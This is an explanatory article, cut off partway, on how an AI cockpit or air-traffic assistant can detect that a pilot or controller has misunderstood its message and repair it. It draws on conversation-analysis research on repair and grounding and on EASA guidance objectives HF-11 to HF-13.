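# How AI systems can detect that an operator has misunderstood them, and repair the misunderstanding

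## Misunderstanding, signs of understanding and repair

An AI system that advises an operator, such as a pilot, air traffic controller or maintenance technician, is useful only if the operator understands its messages as intended. An operator can misunderstand even correct advice. To detect this, the system must rely mostly on what the operator says or does next, as people do in ordinary conversation. The basic ideas come from research on how people detect and fix misunderstandings with each other, much of it from the 1970s to the 1990s.

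Suppose a cockpit assistant tells the pilot of a cruising airliner to "descend flight level 240 after passing RIVER". Flight level 240 is roughly 24,000 feet, and RIVER is a named point on the route, still some miles ahead. The pilot answers "descending two four zero" and starts down at once. The pilot has the right level but is descending too early, and another aircraft may be crossing underneath before RIVER.

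An operator misunderstands a system when they take its message to mean something other than its intended meaning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reserves the word "misinterpretation" for a narrower case. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026), a review that draws on nine fields of research, defines misunderstanding formally. If M is the intended meaning, M̂ is the meaning the listener reconstructs, and d measures the distance between them, a misunderstanding occurs when d(M, M̂) ≥ τ. The threshold τ is the point where the difference begins to matter because the listener would act differently, commit to something different or draw a different conclusion. The review gives no values for d or τ, so the formula defines misunderstanding but can't yet be used to test for it.

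Under this definition, a misunderstanding that nobody notices is still a misunderstanding. Its size is a poor guide to how easily anyone will catch it. A large one may produce visible oddities, while a small one can leave the exchange looking normal. The pilot's reply contains the right number and sounds like any other reply on a flight deck.

An early descent can also have causes other than misunderstanding. The loudspeaker may have crackled, so that the pilot got no usable meaning from the message. This is non-understanding, which the pilot usually notices and can resolve by asking, but a pilot who guesses instead turns it into a misunderstanding. The pilot may have been busy on the radio and missed the message, in which case "descending two four zero" was a reply to a controller. The cause may also be a slip, where the pilot means to wait for RIVER but presses the button that starts the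 descent now instead of the one that prepares it for later. Or the pilot may understand the message but descend early to get out of turbulence. Abbaschian's definition excludes this kind of disagreement, because the listener has understood the message and then rejected it. Finally, if the controller has lifted the restriction and the assistant is still working from the old instruction, the assistant is wrong and the pilot is right to descend.

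The best next step depends on which of these has happened. Repeating the message again helps a pilot who missed it, irritates one who disagrees, and makes matters worse if the assistant has the facts wrong. The pilot's reply and action together narrow down the possibilities somewhat. A slip would probably produce a correct reply, "two four zero after RIVER", followed by the wrong movement. Here the reply and the movement match each other but differ from the message, which suggests a misunderstanding. Estimating how likely that is requires a formal model.

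### How a reply displays an understanding

Conversation analysts, who study recordings of natural talk turn by turn, start from the observation that a reply shows more than its speaker intends. In *Repair after Next Turn*, the sociologist Schegloff (1992) uses the example of "How are you?" answered with "Fine". Starting to speak shows that the second person thought the first had finished. Answering shows that they heard a question, and naming a state instead of saying yes or no shows which kind of question they heard. Keeping to one word shows that they took the question as a courtesy, not an invitation to tell a story.

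"Descending two four zero" likewise shows that the pilot heard the assistant, took the message for an instruction, and took 240 for a level. The word "descending" also suggests that the pilot thinks the instruction applies now, but pilots shorten their replies, and one who fully intended to wait for RIVER might have used the same words. The aircraft's movement is better evidence. Actions also count as replies in this research. In one of Schegloff's examples, a visitor asks a receptionist whether she has a calendar. She reaches for the one on her desk, which shows that she thinks he wants to look up a date, when he actually wants a calendar to keep.

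McRoy and Hirst (1993) point out that neither the speaker nor the listener can know whether the listener has understood, so both use later utterances to check and revise their interpretations. Operators who misunderstand a message believe they have understood it, so a misunderstanding, unlike a non-understanding, seldom prompts them to ask a question. The sender of the message is usually the first who could notice the misunderstanding.

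### Who starts a repair and who completes it

Repair is how speakers fix problems of hearing, speaking or understanding. The classic account is *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977), in which Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks drew on a large collection of taped conversations. They chose the term "repair" over "correction" because people also search for a missing name or restart a correct sentence, and they let obvious errors pass without comment.

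The main distinction Schegloff and colleagues draw is between starting a repair and completing it, since different people may do the two. A speaker who says "this year, I mean this quarter" does both. In another of their recordings, a boy remarks that someone likes "that waider over there", his friend says "Wait-er?", and the boy answers "Waitress, sorry". The friend plainly knew the right word, but he only pointed out the problem and left the boy to fix it. A speaker may also grope for a name that the listener then supplies, or a listener may both spot the problem and fix it. But Schegloff and colleagues found that speakers strongly tend to repair their own talk. They call this a preference, by which they mean a feature of how conversation is organised, not something anyone wants.

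Timing accounts for much of the tendency for speakers to correct themselves rather than be corrected by listeners. The speaker gets the first chances, during the turn and just after it, while listeners hold back. In a game of water tag, a child counting to ten says "six, eleven, eight, nine, ten", and the girl who has noticed the error waits until he reaches ten before she says "Eleven?". Listeners often wait slightly longer than that, and the speaker uses the gap to correct the sentence unprompted. Nearly all repairs begin within three turns: the one containing the trouble, the listener's next turn, and the speaker's turn after that.

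When listeners do start a repair, their wording shows how much they understood. "Huh?" doesn't show which part they missed. "Who?" shows that the trouble is with a reference to a person, "The who?" narrows it to a particular word, and "You mean X?" offers a complete interpretation for the speaker to confirm. People move up this scale if the weaker form fails. In one exchange a listener asks where somebody's cousin teaches, then tries "Columbia?", then "You mean Manhattan?". A cockpit assistant can use the same scale. If the pilot says "Say again?", it should repeat the whole message, but "After where?" shows that the pilot is missing only the name of the point.

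The preference also affects how the assistant should word a repair. The assistant produced the message that went wrong, so if it says "after RIVER", it is repairing its own message, which is normal and inoffensive. Saying "your reply was incorrect" would correct the pilot. Adults rarely correct one another without softening it into a question or a joke, and listeners often hear correction as disagreement. The apparent exception in the 1977 study is the correction of children and perhaps other learners, and an experienced captain will not enjoy being treated like one of them.

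This evidence comes from people misunderstanding other people, mostly in casual conversation. Schegloff and colleagues use phrases such as "overwhelmingly" and "the vast majority" rather than counts, but Abbaschian cites a later survey of twelve languages in which someone started a repair about once every 1.4 minutes, and the repairs took similar forms in all twelve. It is less certain that people do the same with machines. Abbaschian also cites an experiment by Corti and Gillespie in which participants started fewer repairs when they knew that a software agent had generated the words they were hearing or reading, so designers should not rely on operators to say when they haven't understood.

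### Third-position repair

In the RIVER example, the pilot has no reason to ask anything, so the next chance to start a repair is the assistant's. The assistant's message, "descend flight level 240 after passing RIVER", is in first position. The pilot's reply, "descending two four zero", and the start of the descent are in second position, and they show how the pilot understood the message. In third position, the assistant can say "No, not yet. Descend after RIVER." This is third-position repair, in which a speaker corrects a misunderstanding that the listener's response has just revealed. Schegloff calls it the last defence of shared understanding that the structure of conversation systematically provides.

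His clearest case comes from a civil defence headquarters. A press officer asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open, and he starts pointing them out. She answers, "I don't mean on the shelters, I mean on the roads." He says "Oh!", and after eight seconds of silence he checks that she wants to know about the closed ones and begins to list streets. Nothing in the engineer's first answer was false, and only someone who knew what she had meant to ask could have found fault with it.

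Such repairs follow a regular order. They usually open with "no", which puts the listener on alert. If the listener has taken the original remark as a complaint and apologised or made an excuse, the speaker then briefly accepts the apology or excuse. Next, the speaker may reject the mistaken reading ("I don't mean on the shelters") before making the repair itself. The opening "no" can sound like disagreement, but Schegloff argues that it is not, because the rest of the turn deals with the speaker's own earlier words rather than the other person's.

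For the repair proper, speakers have several methods. They can say the same thing again more clearly, which is the obvious thing for a machine to do and which Schegloff found to be quite infrequent. Far more often they say "I mean" and then change something. For the RIVER message the options would look like this:

- a contrast with the mistaken reading: "not now, after RIVER";
- a rewording: "stay at this level until RIVER";
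- a specification: "start down in twelve miles, at RIVER";
- an explanation: "there is traffic below you until RIVER".

Plain repetition may still be useful, even though people seldom choose it. In a noisy cockpit it may be just what the pilot needs, but a pilot who heard every word the first time gains little from hearing them again. In another civil defence recording, made during a hurricane, the director asks about the weather and his engineer replies with gust speeds and wind directions. The director repeats his question more clearly, but he gets an answer in plain terms only after he asks whether it is raining, windy or something else.

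After a repair, the speaker also expects a new response that fits the corrected meaning, and can inspect it as they did the first. The repair has probably worked if the pilot says "after RIVER" and levels off, but it has not if the pilot says "yes" and keeps going down.

A third-position repair can come later than the third turn. A fire dispatcher asks a caller for his house number and the caller answers "No phone". The dispatcher says "Sir?", the caller repeats that he has no phone, and the dispatcher explains only then that he meant the house number. Under Schegloff's rule, the repair follows whatever turn responds to the original message, however much talk lies between. In a cockpit that gap may be long. If the pilot had said nothing and begun to descend four minutes later, after two radio calls and a checklist, the descent would still be the response, and the assistant would have to connect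 it with the right message.

If the sender also misses the misunderstanding, the recipient may still notice it after the sender's next remark. When the visitor who wanted a calendar to keep goes on to ask for one that hangs on the wall, the receptionist reinterprets his first question and says, "Oh, you want one." Schegloff calls this fourth-position repair and warns that he has only a handful of cases. In flight, this kind of repair would require a further remark from the assistant that makes sense only on the correct reading, such as "eight miles to start of descent". A pilot already descending might then notice the error without being told.

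Some misunderstandings are not repaired in the usual positions. Schegloff notes that a speaker sometimes cannot tell that a listener has misunderstood, or how. Ekberg's *Addressing a Source of Trouble Outside of the Repair Space* examines a rare case in which the speakers dealt with the trouble only after those positions had passed. If the pilot had answered "roger" while planning to descend at once, the reply in second position would have shown no misunderstanding, and the assistant would have had nothing to repair until the aircraft began to descend.

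### Grounding: understood well enough

People repair problems in a conversation once they appear, but the psychologists Clark and Schaefer (1989) argue in *Contributing to Discourse* that people also look for positive evidence that a message has been understood. The process of establishing this is called grounding. In their model, every contribution to a conversation has two phases. One person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving some evidence of having understood. The speaker has told the listener something only when both phases are complete.

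The standard for completion is that both parties believe the listener has understood "well enough for current purposes". Perfect understanding is unattainable, and pursuing it would stop all conversation. If the assistant remarks that the destination is cloudy, a brief acknowledgement is enough. A level change with a condition attached needs stronger evidence of understanding, especially of the condition. The two parties may also apply different standards. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, imagine a father explaining a machine to a five-year-old, who is sure he understands long before his father is. A pilot could easily be satisfied before a cautious assistant is, in the same way.

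Acceptance can turn out to be false. In a British recording that Clark and Schaefer discuss, one person asks "who evaluates the property". The other answers that it is whoever you ask, the surveyor for the building society. This answer fits the question and at first seems to show that it was understood. Then the first speaker says no, he meant who decides the asking price. Only the questioner's reaction shows whether the answer rested on the right understanding, so the parties can tell only in hindsight that a message is grounded.

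### Levels of understanding

Clark and Schaefer distinguish four states a listener may be in: not noticing that the speaker said anything, noticing without hearing it correctly, hearing it correctly without understanding it, and understanding what the speaker meant. Clark's later work, which Abbaschian summarises, adds a final step, so that the listener must attend to the speaker, identify the signal, recognise what it means, and then consider the action it proposes. Success at any level requires success at all the levels below it, so evidence of success at one level is also evidence of success at the lower ones, as when a pilot argues with an instruction and has therefore evidently heard it.

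Each failure needs its own remedy:

| Level | Failure in the RIVER example | Repair that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Attending | The pilot is talking to a controller and does not notice the assistant | Get the pilot's attention, then give the whole message |
| Hearing | A chime covers the words "after passing RIVER" | Repeat the lost words clearly |
| Understanding | The pilot hears everything but takes RIVER for a point already behind the aircraft | Reword or specify: "RIVER is twelve miles ahead" |
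| Taking up the proposal | The pilot understands and prefers to descend now | Give the reason, or ask what the pilot intends |

The top row is the missed message from the list of look-alikes, and the bottom row is the disagreement. No row covers a slip of the hand or an error by the system, because either can happen even when nothing went wrong in how the operator received the message.

A listener can understand different parts of one message to different levels. When a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car, stumbling over the last word, she replies "have a car?", which shows that she had no difficulty with the part about her husband. The pilot's reply likewise confirms "descend" and "240" but leaves "after passing RIVER" in doubt. A good repair focuses on those words. Repeating the entire instruction in the same tone again makes them hard to pick out from the parts that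 the pilot already has.

### Why "roger" is weak evidence and a readback is stronger

Clark and Schaefer list five kinds of evidence that a listener has understood, and rank them roughly from weak to strong. The weakest is continued attention, where the pilot keeps listening and looks untroubled. The second is starting on a relevant next step, such as preparing the aircraft for descent. The third is acknowledgement, such as an "uh huh" or a nod. The fourth is demonstration, where the listener shows what they have understood ("so we stay up here until RIVER"). The strongest is display, where the listener repeats the speaker's own words.

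"Roger" is an acknowledgement that the message arrived. A pilot could say it whether planning to descend at RIVER, at once, or at some other point entirely. A readback, in which the listener repeats an instruction aloud so that the sender can check it, is a form of display. It is stronger evidence of understanding because it can reveal an error. People use readbacks without training when exact words matter. Clark and Brennan report that callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back more than 70% of the time. In one of their transcripts, a caller gives his address as forty-nine Skipton Place, the other party repeats "Forty-one", and the caller immediately corrects the error, which an "okay" would have hidden.

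The pilot's "descending two four zero" is a partial readback that confirms the level but omits the condition. An assistant that checks only whether the words it hears are correct will accept it, because they all are. To catch the omission, the assistant has to check whether the reply includes each safety-relevant part of the message.

An operator can read back an instruction in full and still misunderstand it. In *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems*, the computer scientist Traum disputes Clark and Schaefer's placing of verbatim repetition at the top of their ranking. He argues that repetition shows only that the listener perceived the words, while a demonstration also shows some understanding and so is usually stronger evidence. The pilot who thinks RIVER is already behind the aircraft can correctly read back "descend flight level 240 after passing RIVER" and then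 descend immediately. "We stay up here until RIVER" would be a less exact readback, but it would better show that the pilot understood. Verbatim repetition is still better for numbers and names, because the likely error there is mishearing.

Traum's other objection is that a relevant next step may signal acceptance, or it may mean that the listener never noticed the message. He proposes asking whether the step would have made just as much sense without the message. If so, it is weak evidence of understanding. For example, a pilot who starts down at about the time they had already planned to has shown the assistant almost nothing. If the flight plan called for 260 and the pilot instead sets the 240 given in the message, the assistant can tell that the pilot at least received the number.

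Traum cites proofs that no number of acknowledgements can guarantee perfect mutual belief over a noisy channel. Whoever sends the last one cannot be sure that it arrived, and confirming it only creates a new last one. People avoid this endless sequence by accepting less than certainty. In Clark and Schaefer's account, each confirmation needs weaker evidence than the one before, so an exchange about a library number goes from a repetition to a "yes" to a "thanks very much" and then stops.

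A machine can also mislead its user by confidently acknowledging a message it has misunderstood. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (Bensen, 2026) describes a chat in which Bensen told a language model that he would return to a software framework later but had to get away from it that day. The model opened with "Got it" and then reversed his meaning by ruling out ever returning. In this case the machine misunderstood the person, and the example comes from one author's own sessions.

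Traum offers a simpler scheme than Clark and Schaefer's for a system that must act in the middle of an exchange. It assigns each message a state and updates that state after every utterance, without waiting for later evidence. The RIVER message starts out as needing acknowledgement. The pilot's reply moves it to grounded, which Traum treats as a current best guess. When the aircraft leaves its level early, the assistant issues a repair, and the message goes back to needing acknowledgement. The scheme recognises only "grounded" and "ungrounded", which Traum concedes is an oversimplification. It would have accepted either "roger" or a full readback.

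### What a repair costs in each medium

People do not ground everything as thoroughly as they could, because grounding takes work. Clark and Brennan hold that the parties try to keep their combined effort low, and that what takes little effort depends on the medium. They describe media by eight properties, including whether the parties can see each other, whether a message arrives as the sender produces it, and whether the receiver can go back to it. They also list eleven burdens that vary with these properties. On the telephone, a quick "mm" takes little effort and doesn't interrupt the speaker. A study that Clark and Schaefer cite found such follow-ups after 50% of answers on the telephone and 36% face to face, where people may nod instead. On a shared radio channel, where listeners can hear only one party at a time, changing speakers takes more effort, so people try to do more within a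 turn.

In speech, a speaker who notices a fault can repair it within a second. In letters or email, where messages don't arrive at once, a repair that depends on the other person takes much more time and effort, so writers revise before sending. Faults also tend to cause further faults, so a late repair has more to undo. In the case of the descending aircraft, each second of delay takes it further from its proper level.

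An assistant can compose and speak a sentence with almost no effort, but listening to it takes the pilot's attention away from something else. This is a reason to word the first message carefully and to keep repairs short, limited to the part in doubt. It is also a reason to use text, because unlike speech, a line reading "FL240 AFTER RIVER" stays on the display for the pilot to check at a convenient moment. But the assistant cannot tell from the display whether the pilot has read the line, and a pilot who does not suspect a misunderstanding has no reason to look. Clark and Brennan suggest that switching to a different medium may be one way to reduce the effort of a repair, but they infer this from their framework and report no experiment that tests it.

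## What European aviation guidance asks of AI systems

On 6 March 2024 EASA, which certifies aircraft designs in the European Union, published Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning. The paper sets out what EASA expects of AI systems that companies want to use in aviation. Three of its objectives, HF-11 to HF-13, together describe a system that can detect when a person may have misunderstood its spoken message, let that person know, and resolve the misunderstanding.

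Each objective addresses the "applicant", the company seeking approval. Most come with "anticipated means of compliance", which are early suggestions for meeting them. The "end user" is the operator. HF-11 to HF-13 apply to spoken natural language, so they would not cover an assistant that gave the RIVER instruction only as text.

The objectives also depend on the system's AI level. A Level 1A system augments what the operator already does, for example by improving a traffic display. A Level 1B system advises the operator on decisions, such as which airport is best for a diversion. A Level 2A system carries out tasks under a fixed division of work, while a Level 2B system shares its view of the situation and renegotiates who does what. EASA considers existing interface rules sufficient for Level 1A and adds principles for explaining outputs at Level 1B. The wider human-factors objectives,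 including HF-10 to HF-14 and HF-21 to HF-25, are for Levels 2A and 2B. A table specifies which levels each objective applies to, and may limit an objective to Level 2B. This grouping by level does not cover EXP-09, on recording, which belongs to the chapter on AI assurance.

The boundary between Levels 1B and 2B is awkward. An assistant that only advises a pilot when to descend seems to be Level 1B, yet the pilot can misunderstand it as easily as they can misunderstand a virtual co-pilot at Level 2B.

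### Two definitions of misinterpretation

In the text under HF-11, EASA divides understanding into two steps. The listener recovers the literal meaning, then fills in what the speaker left unsaid. "Misunderstanding" is a failure to recover all of the literal meaning, as when a radio signal cuts in and out or a chime keeps the pilot from hearing "after passing RIVER". "Misinterpretation" is filling in the rest in a way the speaker did not intend, as when the pilot thinks the aircraft has already passed RIVER.

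Part of what EASA calls "misunderstanding" is therefore what linguists call non-understanding. Conversation researchers use "misunderstanding" more broadly, to cover both of EASA's terms.

The text under HF-12 gives a second, wider definition of misinterpretation as understanding something "incorrectly or inaccurately", often because of a mistake in interpreting information, signals or communications. The error no longer has to concern something unsaid. If a pilot hears "240" as "220", that is a misinterpretation under this definition but a misunderstanding under the first, because the pilot failed to recover the literal meaning. The difference matters little for repair, because HF-13 covers both. It matters more for testing, because an applicant counting the misinterpretations a system caught could get different totals from the same recordings, depending on the definition used.

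The objectives also differ in who misunderstands whom. HF-10 concerns a machine that misunderstands a person. The system should process the user's requests, responses and reactions, and show how it has interpreted the user's intent, so that the user can easily spot a mistake. HF-11 to HF-13 mainly concern a person who misunderstands the machine. But the discussion of HF-12 includes cases where the user is dealing with something missing from the system's picture of the situation, so the system cannot interpret the user's reply correctly. For example, an assistant that has no record that the RIVER restriction was lifted would classify the pilot's correct descent as a misinterpretation.

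### Four cues that something has gone wrong

Under HF-11 the system should monitor both what the crew say in reply and what they do with the controls. HF-12 adds repeated requests and later corrections, along with a general check on whether the exchange produced the expected result. Applied to the RIVER example, the cues look like this:

| Cue | What the assistant might observe | Main difficulty |
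|---|---|---|
| Unexpected reply | "Descending two four zero", with no mention of RIVER | A pilot who understood may also leave the condition out |
| Unexpected control input | The pilot starts the descent twelve miles early | A slip or a deliberate choice looks the same |
| Repeated requests in a short period | "Say again the level?", then "After where?" | A pilot who feels sure of the message has no reason to ask |
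| Later correction | The pilot starts down, then levels off | The aircraft has already left its level |

The first two cues are the useful ones here. A later correction may mean the pilot has already noticed the mistake, in which case a repair would only add to the talk in the cockpit. The correction is still worth recording, because it helps an engineer work out afterwards what the pilot believed.

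To do any of this, the assistant needs an expectation to compare the pilot's behaviour with. EASA addresses this need in HF-01 by asking for a "situation representation", which combines the state of the environment, the system and the operator. It chose this term over "situation awareness" to avoid personifying the AI. In the RIVER case, the assistant would need its original message, the aircraft's position and level, the location of RIVER and the settings on the autopilot panel. A system connected only to a microphone could detect that the reply left out RIVER, but not that the descent had begun.

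### What the system should do next

A system that meets HF-11 should try to strengthen the user's understanding once it detects an inappropriate response. EASA suggests that the system get the user's attention before speaking, keep messages clear and concise, question the user's intent after an apparent misunderstanding, and give the user a chance to ask questions. The first two come too late for the message that failed, so they are precautions for the next one.

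Under HF-11, the system should also notify users that they may have misunderstood. HF-11 doesn't prescribe any wording, so the assistant could tell a captain "not yet, descend after RIVER". This makes the problem as plain as the literal version, "you may have misunderstood", which is the kind of correction of others that Schegloff and colleagues found people avoid.

HF-13 contains the longer list of remedies:

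| Remedy | In the RIVER example |
|---|---|
| Repeat the message and stress the misunderstood part | "Descend flight level 240 *after passing RIVER*" |
| Ask a question | "Are you descending now or at RIVER?" |
| Add context | "RIVER is twelve miles ahead" |
| Give the rationale | "There is traffic below you until RIVER" |
| Refer to an earlier exchange that went wrong | "As with the last restriction, start down at the point, not before" |
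| Change the modality or delivery | Speak louder, show "FL240 AFTER RIVER" on a display, or use a vibration to draw attention to it |

The list has no order of preference, and the system may combine remedies. The system should have several available and use the most appropriate one at the right time. The list includes no experimental evidence that any of the remedies works, which is a matter for separate studies.

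To stress the right words, the assistant must know which part the pilot misunderstood. To give the rationale, it must know why the restriction exists. If the controller never gave a reason, the assistant should not guess that it was crossing traffic. EXP-17 separately asks applicants to ensure that explanations are valid. Under EXP-13, the amount of detail should depend on the user's expertise and the time available, so a pilot who is already descending should get a few words at most.

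Unlike the other remedies, asking a question also helps the system diagnose the problem. HF-11 and HF-12 cover a "possible" problem and HF-13 a "confirmed" one, but EASA does not explain how a system gets from one to the other. If the assistant asks "Are you descending now or at RIVER?" and the pilot says "Now, we're getting out of this turbulence", the assistant learns that the pilot may not have misunderstood at all. If the pilot says "Oh, at RIVER", the answer confirms the misunderstanding and very likely repairs it. The drawback is that the aircraft keeps descending while they talk.

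### Interrupting and changing channel

Under HF-14, the assistant should not interfere with the user's other conversations or activities, so it should take turns, leave pauses for others and stay silent when the user is busy. It should also pick up the signs that a speaker has finished, such as "roger, out", and recognise when a question is for somebody else. EASA acknowledges that an AI system may not have access to the non-verbal cues people use for this in ordinary conversation.

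The guidance makes an exception for messages that have a higher priority than background discussion in the cockpit, when nobody is dealing with the priority message or emergency. Suppose the aircraft leaves its level early and descends towards other traffic while the pilot is talking to a controller. The descent seems urgent enough for the exception, but a radio call is not background discussion, and the controller may be giving a new clearance that changes the situation. The guidance has no scale of urgency for settling such a case.

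The assistant can avoid part of the difficulty by using another channel. Under HF-24, the system should combine or adapt modalities to suit the task and the surroundings, using voice when the user's hands are busy and visual or tactile feedback when the user is listening to something else. While the pilot talks to the controller, the assistant could highlight the restriction on the navigation display. Under HF-25, the system should make such changes automatically, based on the operator's state, the situation and the operator's preferences. At first, it should propose the change and let the user override it. That is sensible for a lasting change of settings, but a visual warning is of little help if the pilot must first decide whether to accept it.

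HF-21 to HF-23 cover what should happen when spoken interaction stops working well. The main concern is that the machine will misunderstand its user, because cockpits are noisy and stress changes how people speak. Both the user and the system should be able to end natural speech. The system should track how well it is interpreting the user, announce when it is going to suspend speech, and say which other modes will replace it. It should also confirm that the replacement is working and provide a way back to speech. Muting the voice alone is not acceptable, because the information still has to reach the operator and attract attention. Under HF-22, the system should assess the performance of the dialogue, but no method is suggested. The closest thing to a measure is a remark under HF-21 that users will probably notice the decline through repeated attempts to complete the same interaction.

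Another fallback is "spoken procedural language", fixed phrases like those that pilots and controllers use on the radio. Each message identifies a parameter, its value and any qualifier, and has a set form of acknowledgement. In the RIVER message, the parameter is "level", the value is "240" and the qualifier is "after RIVER". If the reply must follow the same pattern, a missing qualifier is clearly an omission rather than a natural abbreviation. However, users have to remember the phrases, and fixed phrases work badly for anything that depends on context.

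EASA's advice on when to fall back on fixed phrases is inconsistent. In discussing HF-21, it calls them "not an alternative" when noise or altered speech degrades the natural-language interface, but for HF-23 it suggests switching from natural speech to fixed phrases when performance degrades. A reasonable reading is that fixed phrases help when loose wording caused the trouble, and that a screen is better when the system or the pilot can't hear clearly. To choose between them, a system would have to identify the cause of the trouble as well as detect it.

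### Keeping a record

Under EXP-09, the applicant should provide a way to record the data needed to explain afterwards how the system behaved and interacted with the user. EASA describes three purposes for this data: safety monitoring by the organisation that uses the system, continuing assessment by the applicant, and official accident investigation. Recording should start automatically, before or when the system begins operating.

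For accident investigation, the recording should let investigators identify when communication between the system and the user was degraded. It may need to include the user's voice communications with other people, or even images of the user's actions at the workstation. In the RIVER case, a useful record would contain the assistant's message, the pilot's exact reply, the selected level, the moment the descent began, any repair and the pilot's next response.

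Such records could also help an applicant count misses and false alarms, but only if they include exchanges the system did not flag. A log of only detected misunderstandings would contain no misses. Someone would also have to review the unflagged exchanges and compare the intended meaning of the assistant's messages with what the operator did.

### What EASA leaves undefined

The objectives set no minimum detection rate and no maximum false alarm rate. An applicant could claim the ability described in HF-12 whether its system caught one in three misunderstandings or nearly all of them. Under another objective, SA-03, applicants should set their own target values and thresholds for continuing safety assessment. A company could therefore supply the missing limits, but two companies might choose very different ones.

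The guidance also sets no time limit. Remedies should come "at the appropriate time", and the repeated requests that count as a cue should fall within a "short period". The closest it comes to a deadline is in HF-07, on poor decisions in time-critical situations, under which the system should leave the user enough time to act. For the RIVER assistant, the usable limit would depend on how soon the aircraft could conflict with traffic below, which an applicant could calculate.

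The most serious gap is that the guidance gives no test for telling misunderstanding from disagreement. Under HF-11, an "inappropriate response" triggers repair, but that response could come from a pilot who missed the condition or from one who descended early to escape turbulence. EASA clearly expects operators to disagree, since under companion objectives to HF-05 and HF-06 the system should accept the rejection of its proposal and respond to the user's arguments. But these objectives are not linked to those on misunderstanding, so a system could meet both sets and still correct a pilot who had understood it.

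### Legal status and later proposals

The Concept Paper is guidance, and EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives that is not yet definitive or detailed. Applicants can use it to prepare for approval until formal rules exist, and EASA may apply parts of it to individual certification projects. Meeting every objective does not guarantee approval. Initially, EASA will accept only applications that keep machine learning out of the most safety-critical components, which could exclude some assistants regardless of how well they communicate.

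Existing cockpit rules partly overlap with the AI guidance. Certification specification CS 25.1302 requires equipment on large aeroplanes to help crews manage errors that arise from using it. By contrast, EU regulation contains no specific human-factors requirements for the design of air traffic controllers' equipment.

In November 2025 EASA moved towards formal rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as a proposed set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the notice covers Level 1 and Level 2 systems and includes human factors, and a second notice is due in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's summary does not mention misunderstanding or misinterpretation, so it does not show whether HF-11 to HF-13 carry over into the proposed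 specifications.

The notice responds to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them "to correctly interpret the high-risk AI system's output", taking into account the interpretation tools and methods available. HF-12 goes further, since under it the system should also detect when the interpretation has failed. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to disregard or override the output, which is another reason for a system not to treat every departure from its advice as a misunderstanding.

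The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products covered by existing EU safety laws from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. For aviation, much depends on the sector's own rules. Article 108 obliges the Commission to take Article 14 and its neighbouring requirements into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI systems that serve as safety components, and NPA 2025-07 is part of that work.

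On 3 June 2026 EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper for comment until 12 August. EASA (2026) says it extends Issue 02 to cover reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, where the human may supervise remotely or be absent. A remote supervisor would still need to understand the system's messages, but might give it fewer replies and control inputs from which to detect a misunderstanding. The announcement contains nothing about changes to HF-11 to HF-13. EASA (2026) still called the document "Proposed Issue 03" in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities.

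### Kirwan's requirements and three prototypes

Kirwan (2025), in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, turned the general aims into 165 questions for design teams. Of these, 51 overlap with EASA's guidance, and many of the others concern matters such as training, staffing and whether users will accept the system. Twenty-one questions deal with communication, including one about how a system that uses natural language stays sensitive to context to prevent misunderstandings. HF-11 to HF-13, by contrast, apply when prevention has failed.

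Between December 2023 and January 2025, the teams behind three prototypes worked through the questions, with each team usually taking a full day. FOCUS helps a single pilot recover from a sudden shock such as a lightning strike. COMBI proposes up to three airports for a diversion in under a minute, a task that typically takes a crew 12 to 15 minutes. ISA suggests the order in which aircraft should use a runway. The teams found the exercise useful, and the review of FOCUS alone raised 27 points for further work, including possible interference with other alerts during an emergency.

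One question was whether the AI could detect human errors or misjudgements and then report or correct them. The answer recorded for the three prototypes was yes, but the reasons concern how the operator handles the situation more than how well they understand the system's messages. COMBI could show a crew that they had forgotten a factor in choosing an airport, and ISA could alert a controller to something they had overlooked. Kirwan gives these as potential benefits and reports no detection rates.

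FOCUS comes closest to the ability that EASA describes. It tracks the pilot's eyes and, if the pilot is looking elsewhere, highlights the instrument that the emergency procedure requires them to look at. Once the pilot has looked there, it moves on to the next instrument. This checks only that the pilot has attended to the prompt, which is the lowest of Clark's levels of understanding, so a pilot who looks at the vertical speed but misreads it would still pass.

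The simulations are also relevant to the choice of remedy. The first trials of FOCUS, with five pilots, led to a suggestion that a voice should back up the visual prompts, and the developers added one. Explanations were less useful there because pilots had little time for them while regaining control. They may be more useful during a diversion, and COMBI lets crews examine the reasons behind its suggestions.

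ISA shows the controller a revised runway order with a one-line explanation, and the change takes effect if the controller does nothing for a short time. This saves effort when the controller has read the new order correctly and agrees with it. But a controller who sees nothing to object to because they misread the order will also do nothing, so ISA can't detect the misunderstanding from the lack of a response.

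## Inferring a misunderstanding and deciding whether to speak up

A system can infer a misunderstanding only from a response that is more likely if the operator has misunderstood than if they have not. A controller's silence about ISA's runway order does not meet this condition. Each time the system sends a message, it can predict what an operator who understood would say and do, and treat any departure from that prediction as evidence of trouble. Bensen calls such departures negative evidence and gives as examples a missing answer, a misaligned response and a request for clarification.

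After the RIVER message, the assistant would expect a reply containing both "240" and "RIVER", a new setting of 240 on the autopilot panel, and no change of level for the next twelve miles.

### Predicting the response

DIALOGOS, a telephone enquiry service for the Italian railways, used predictions of this kind in the 1990s. *On the use of expectations for detecting and repairing human-machine miscommunication* (Danieli, 1996) describes how the system listed the answers that would fit after each of its turns. In one call, the caller asked to go to Roma, but the speech recogniser returned Arona. The system said, "To Arona. What is your point of departure?" Its list included the name of a departure city, a plain denial of Arona, and the name of a new destination. The caller said she was going to Roma, which matched the last item because it denies Arona by stating a different destination. The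 system dropped its prediction about the departure city, went back to the point where it had recorded the destination, and asked, "Are you going to Roma?"

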